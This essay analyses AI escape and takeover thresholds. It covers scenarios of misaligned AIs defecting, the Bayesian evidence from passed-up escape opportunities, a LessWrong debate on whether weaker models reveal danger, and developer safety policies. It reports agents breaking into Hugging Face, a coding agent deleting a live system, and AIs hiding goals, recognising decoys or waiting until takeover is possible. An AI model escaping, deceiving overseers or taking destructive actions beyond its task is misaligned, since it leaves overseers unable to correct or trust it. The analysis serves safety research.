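AIs with poor odds of success can still cause a disaster. In Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, weak AIs defect because they expect stronger rivals to make their odds even worse. Some of them have one of the dangerous skills and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

Suppose ten such AIs each have a 2% chance of taking over and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and their chances are independent. The probability that at least one takes over is 18%, but the probability of at least one catastrophe is 89%. An AI that cares only about controlling the future will compare its 2% chance of taking over with what it would get by waiting, and it will ignore the 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

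This scenario requires several AIs that are free to act, each with a reason to believe that waiting is hopeless. Current AIs don't seem to have such a reason, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently only trying to beat a test.

Their chances wouldn't be independent, either, because each attack would change the world that the next AI faced. Sotala borrows the idea of "global turbulence" from Bostrom and colleagues. When a catastrophe strains institutions, people find it harder to coordinate and plan ahead, and the next AI to get out of control may do even more damage. For example, a government that has just lost its power grid could hardly search data centres. An AI that failed could therefore help another succeed, even if the two had completely different goals.

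### Would a failed escape serve as a warning?

Many people expect that a failed escape would make the world safer. The attempt would be much harder to dismiss than a laboratory test, since the AI would have acted against real defences without anyone asking it to. Investigators might capture a copy and study it, which the players in RAND's exercises wanted to be able to do. Developers would learn which defences had failed. In 2026, two smaller incidents led OpenAI to find and repair flaws it hadn't known about, which gives this view some support.

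The If Anyone Builds It website is much less hopeful, because companies have explained away earlier incidents by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. It also argues that companies find it hard to switch off something that earns them money. The pauses count against the strongest version of this claim, since OpenAI did stop, though not for long. But companies could use the incompetence excuse after any failed escape, because an AI that failed was by definition not good enough to succeed.

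People may not recognise the warning. In December 2025 a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, received a routine bug to fix. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues treat this as an example of how people can lose control of an AI, but someone else could reasonably call it a software accident. They also mention a monitoring project that has documented hundreds of incidents of worrying AI behaviour, so one more may not change anybody's mind.

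A failed escape is most useful as a warning when people know for certain that an AI was responsible and the damage is small. Then they can learn from it while their institutions still work. If ten million people died, nobody would need convincing that AI was dangerous, but the survivors might be too busy with the consequences to make it safer. They might also blame another country, which could start a war. If some copies of the AI were still at large, people would have to deal with them while deciding what to do about the next model.

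A warning also doesn't help much if people fix only what went wrong last time. If a clumsy AI escapes through an unpatched server, for example, its developer would just patch its servers. The next AI may be able to read the public report on the incident and learn how people detected the first one.

A failed escape could also lead other misaligned AIs to act sooner, if they expected their developers to respond by retraining or retiring many models. An AI that could still escape might attempt it at odds it would previously have rejected. After a failed escape, a developer should therefore secure its models' weights before announcing what it will do with the models.

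## What good behaviour after the first threshold shows

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models could have copied its weights to an outside server at any time in the past year, but never tried. Whether the developer should conclude that the model shares its goals depends on what a misaligned model would have done with the same opportunity.

### Learning from an escape that didn't happen

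Suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that the AI was misaligned, and that an aligned AI never tries to escape. Among 1,000 such AIs, 800 are aligned, and all of them stay. If each of the 200 misaligned AIs has a 90% chance of trying to escape, about 180 try and 20 stay. Of the 820 that stay, 20 are misaligned, or about 2%. If each misaligned AI has only a 30% chance of trying, about 140 of them stay, and about 15% of all the AIs that stay are misaligned.

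If *m* is the chance of misalignment beforehand and *t* is the chance that a misaligned AI would have tried, the chance of misalignment afterwards is:

*m*(1 − *t*) ÷ [*m*(1 − *t*) + 1 − *m*]

| Chance that a misaligned AI would have tried (*t*) | Chance of misalignment if it stayed, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 41% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% |

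Good behaviour after an AI becomes able to escape is very reassuring if a misaligned AI would defect as soon as it could escape, but it is almost no evidence of alignment if, as Bostrom argues, such an AI would wait until it could take over. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its AI is misaligned, and wants that chance to be below 1% before it puts the AI in charge of an army. For good behaviour to lower the chance that far, the developer would have to believe there was at least a 96% chance that a misaligned AI would already have tried to escape.

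Good security makes this evidence weaker, because better monitoring could keep a misaligned AI from leaving. The monitoring is still worth having, but a developer that trusts it to deter escapes shouldn't also treat the absence of escapes as strong evidence that the AI has good goals.

Staying is also stronger evidence against some kinds of misalignment than others. Suppose half of the misaligned AIs want something small that their developer won't provide, and try to escape with a probability of 0.9. The other half want to control the future and try with a probability of 0.05. Among the AIs that stay, about 12% are misaligned, and nine in ten of those are the ambitious kind, which is the most likely to attempt a takeover later.

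Watching an AI pass up more opportunities to escape may not give us much more evidence that it is aligned. If a misaligned AI makes a fresh choice each time and tries to escape with a probability of 0.3, ten passed-up opportunities reduce the chance of misalignment from 20% to under 1%. But an AI that has decided to wait will pass up all ten for the same reason. If 30% of misaligned AIs always try and the rest never do, the first passed-up opportunity reduces the chance from 20% to about 15%, and the next nine leave it there.

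The developer also has to notice attempts. If misaligned AIs have a 90% chance of trying but the developer misses half of the attempts, a clean record lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 12%.

An escape attempt is more informative than the absence of one, but it isn't proof of misalignment if aligned AIs sometimes escape by mistake, for instance in a badly configured test. If an aligned AI has a 5% chance of escaping by mistake and a misaligned one has a 90% chance of trying to escape, an attempt raises the probability of misalignment from 20% to 82%. If the misaligned AI has only a 30% chance of trying, the probability rises to 60%.

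### What the AI must have known and believed

An AI can't turn down an opportunity it doesn't know about. Most of the July agents may never have found the message board, for example, and a model that could steal its own weights if asked may never have looked for a way to do it.

The AI also has to believe that the opportunity is real. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to install decoys in its systems, including fake model weights, to catch anyone who tried to steal the real ones. A model that has read about such decoys has a reason to leave alone any weights it finds, whatever its goals are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a misaligned AI notices an opportunity, a 50% chance that it then believes in it, and a 90% chance that it then tries to escape. The overall chance that it tries is about 23%, so if the AI makes no attempt, an initial 20% estimate of the chance that it is misaligned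 falls only to about 16%.

A developer can learn more from the AI's written reasoning, if the reasoning is honest. If the AI stays but writes that it would probably get caught escaping, that is evidence of misalignment. If the AI finds a security flaw that gives it access to its weights and reports the flaw to the security team, that is much better evidence of alignment than if it does nothing.

Developers can use decoys to test how an AI behaves when it seems able to escape, but they can hardly do the same for takeover. A server with what looks like a path to the weights might fool a capable model. Convincing a model that it could defeat every government would be much harder, because it would have to believe in a whole false world.

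### Would weaker models give the danger away?

A developer has evidence from the behaviour of earlier models as well as the current one. In the comments on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post, an alignment researcher at OpenAI argues that dangerous tendencies would show up in weaker models first.

The researcher was replying to a distinction in Yudkowsky and Soares's book between the period *Before* an AI is strong enough to kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals, and the period *After*, when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. Researchers have to align AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After, when the AI has an option it never had in testing. In the book's online supplement, they compare this to making a colleague, Bob, mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. The townspeople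 can still beat Bob up, so his good behaviour there shows little about what he would do with an army.

The OpenAI researcher answers that there will be many Bobs. The first might work as an intern, later ones as junior and then senior staff, and eventually one might be the real mayor of a town and another the governor of a province. If all of them secretly wanted power, every one would have to hide it perfectly while still making mistakes in the rest of its work. The researcher finds this very unlikely, and argues that if AI ends in disaster, it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

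The argument depends on models' abilities and tendencies changing gradually. The length of tasks that models can complete has roughly quadrupled each year, so there should be noticeable gaps between a model that hacks as well as a top expert, one that matches a top team and one that matches a powerful state. The researcher expects the tendency to act covertly to change gradually too. For developers to get no warning, some model would have to develop that tendency, care only about taking over the world, identify with later models and wait for one of them to act. Many copies of a model also run at once, and some might misjudge their chances. If one copy in 100,000 did so, a million copies would produce about ten attempts.

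OpenAI has a stake in this argument because it has long relied on releasing models gradually and learning from the results. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) credited this practice with improving its safety work.

An AI that can escape but not take over fits neither of Yudkowsky and Soares's categories, because it may be able to put a copy of itself where its developers can't retrain it, but it can't kill everyone. The continuity argument is strongest here, because misaligned models would have real opportunities to do something serious and people would probably survive the result. The incidents of 2026 fit the prediction that failures would come early and grow, although the agents were apparently trying to beat a test.

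Several people in the discussion were unconvinced. One replied that developers can fix every failure they see and still miss one in the last model. A monitoring system gets its final test only when an AI really can take over, and nobody can repeat that test if the system fails. Much earlier, the monitors might have missed a brief thought in which the AI decided not to consider takeover until it could win.

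Another participant said that if misaligned AIs reliably hide their goals above some level of ability, and can take over only at a much higher level, researchers can catch and study only the AIs below the first level. Those AIs may differ from the others because they are bad at hiding. If AIs learn to hide before they can escape, the years between when they can escape and when they can take over will look peaceful whatever the AIs want. If they learn later, some will probably try to escape before they can hide their goals, and get caught. The July agents seem to be below the level at which AIs reliably hide their goals, since they wrote openly about breaking into companies.

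A model also wouldn't need to identify with later models to wait for them, if similar training had given them all similar goals.

Others accepted that failures would be visible but doubted that anyone would learn enough from them. One complained that developers patch each failure separately without fixing the underlying problem. Another wanted developers to wait to make models more capable until the models stopped lying in their reasoning and deleting people's code. A third warned against just driving the measured failure rate towards zero, because a falling rate looks like progress. The OpenAI researcher conceded that people might explain the failures away, and that the argument would be weaker if superintelligence came from a method other than scaling up current models.

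A developer could try to get evidence from nearer the point of takeover by provoking an early attempt. One commenter imagines an AI that will try to take over once it believes its chance of success has reached 23%. Its actual chance rises by one percentage point a day, but its developer makes it overestimate that chance by five points, so it tries on day 18, when the actual chance is 18%. If the developer stops it, researchers can study an AI that has shown its intentions.

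But an 18% chance of takeover is far too high for an experiment. If the developer ran five such experiments and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be 63%. Nobody would know the AI's threshold in advance, and if it were 99%, the same trick would provoke an attempt with a 94% chance of success. The experiments might just teach the AI to wait a few days longer. A similar experiment near the escape threshold, with fake weights and a small model, would risk far less.

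Even with these weaknesses, the continuity argument is a better reason for optimism than one model's good behaviour, because models from different generations won't all make the same mistakes. Suppose the 20% is the chance that a company's whole series of models is misaligned, and each misaligned model has an independent 30% chance of revealing it. Five generations without an incident would reduce the chance of misalignment to about 4%, but it would stay at 20% if the models had all learned to hide their misalignment.

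Developers already use this kind of reasoning. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. It also relies on experiments with deliberately harmful training and on direct tests of the models. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would undermine the continuity argument. It also acknowledges that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, which would make good behaviour in tests less informative.

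### What company policies say about replication

If good behaviour after the escape threshold is weak evidence, developers need rules that don't depend on that behaviour. Their safety policies list capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, but autonomous replication is no longer prominent among them.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, placed a model at ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, if it showed early signs of autonomous replication. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on LessWrong, Anthropic tested for a warning sign by giving the model five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and a model that passed at least half of the tasks had reached the warning line. Claude Opus 4.6 would probably have crossed that line, since its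 time horizon is about 12 hours.

Anthropic had already relaxed the rule in 2024 by reducing replication to a "checkpoint". A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that Anthropic had not explained the change. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* adds that the old policy was about containment, including stopping a model from stealing its own weights, while the new one was only about security against thieves.

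Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has no threshold for replication in its main table. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AIs that have extensive access and some capacity for deception, and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AIs that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

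The sabotage threshold covers a danger that a replication threshold would miss, because an AI like CoCo-Q can do damage without escaping. It applies whether the damage is deliberate or accidental, so it also covers agents that are only trying to finish a task.

Anthropic still applies ASL-3 protections because of the risk from weapons, so its model weights have some of the protection that the ability to replicate would once have triggered. But in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security has to stop, and a misaligned agent inside the company would resemble such an insider.

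OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved replication to a research category. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It requires safeguards before release for capabilities rated High, and during development for those rated Critical. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that a High rating in cybersecurity probably also triggers safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company.

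Hacking ability is therefore a partial proxy for the ability to escape. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's stricter measures included isolated test environments and better encryption of the weights, which would also make it harder for Astra to escape. But a different OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI announced that any model might be Critical. A model can escape through a badly secured server without being a world-class hacker.

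OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, has three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second if it can do an expert's work and reliably evade detection. Examples for the third include gaining resources while people actively try to stop it, which is close to surviving a serious effort to shut it down. None of the tiers includes replication by itself. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

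Few other developers set explicit replication thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and lists autonomous replication by name for only one, the coding company Magic. Some of the others have broader categories that could include it, such as loss of control or misalignment.

The policies were still changing in late 2026. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. In November Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report citing the Financial Times.

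OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same month, describes rules that apply even before a replication test. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. One reason OpenAI gives is that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

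### Which threshold should trigger action?

The best reason for developers to act at the escape threshold is that they can still correct their mistakes. Nobody can recall weights once they have left, but people still have time to respond if the AI can't yet take over. Researchers can also measure many of the skills that escape requires, whereas nobody can realistically test whether an AI could take over the world. And if an AI wants something modest or expects its developer to replace it soon, it may defect at this threshold.

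There are good objections to making replication a strict limit. Some open-weight models can already copy themselves to badly defended machines in experiments, so halting development at the first successful copy would stop much of the industry over models that pose little danger on their own. Protecting the weights of an open-weight model does nothing after release, so the developer would have to act before publishing them. The same model could be over the threshold at one developer and under it at another.

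A company that pauses alone may not make the world safer, because if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Anthropic gives this as its reason for separating what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. This is a reasonable argument against a long pause at the first threshold, but a weak one against spending more on security there, because a company can protect its weights without waiting for its rivals.

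Takeover is the threshold that matters most, but it is a poor signal to act on because, as Huang and colleagues point out, loss of control may become evident only when it is too late to prevent. Developers therefore need an earlier sign. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a plausible one, since AIs that did all of a company's research would be in a good position to gain power. However, it is also hard to measure whether a model has reached that threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of it, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective.

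A sensible policy would set different requirements at the two thresholds. Once a model might be able to escape, the developer should assume that it could be misaligned and focus on measures that work whatever its goals are. These include requiring two people to approve access to weights, cutting training off from the internet and preparing to find escaped copies. Before a model gains enough power to make takeover plausible, the developer should also require strong evidence about its goals. A long record without escapes should count for little as evidence unless the developer can show that a misaligned model would have known it could leave, believed the opportunity was real and had good reason to take it.
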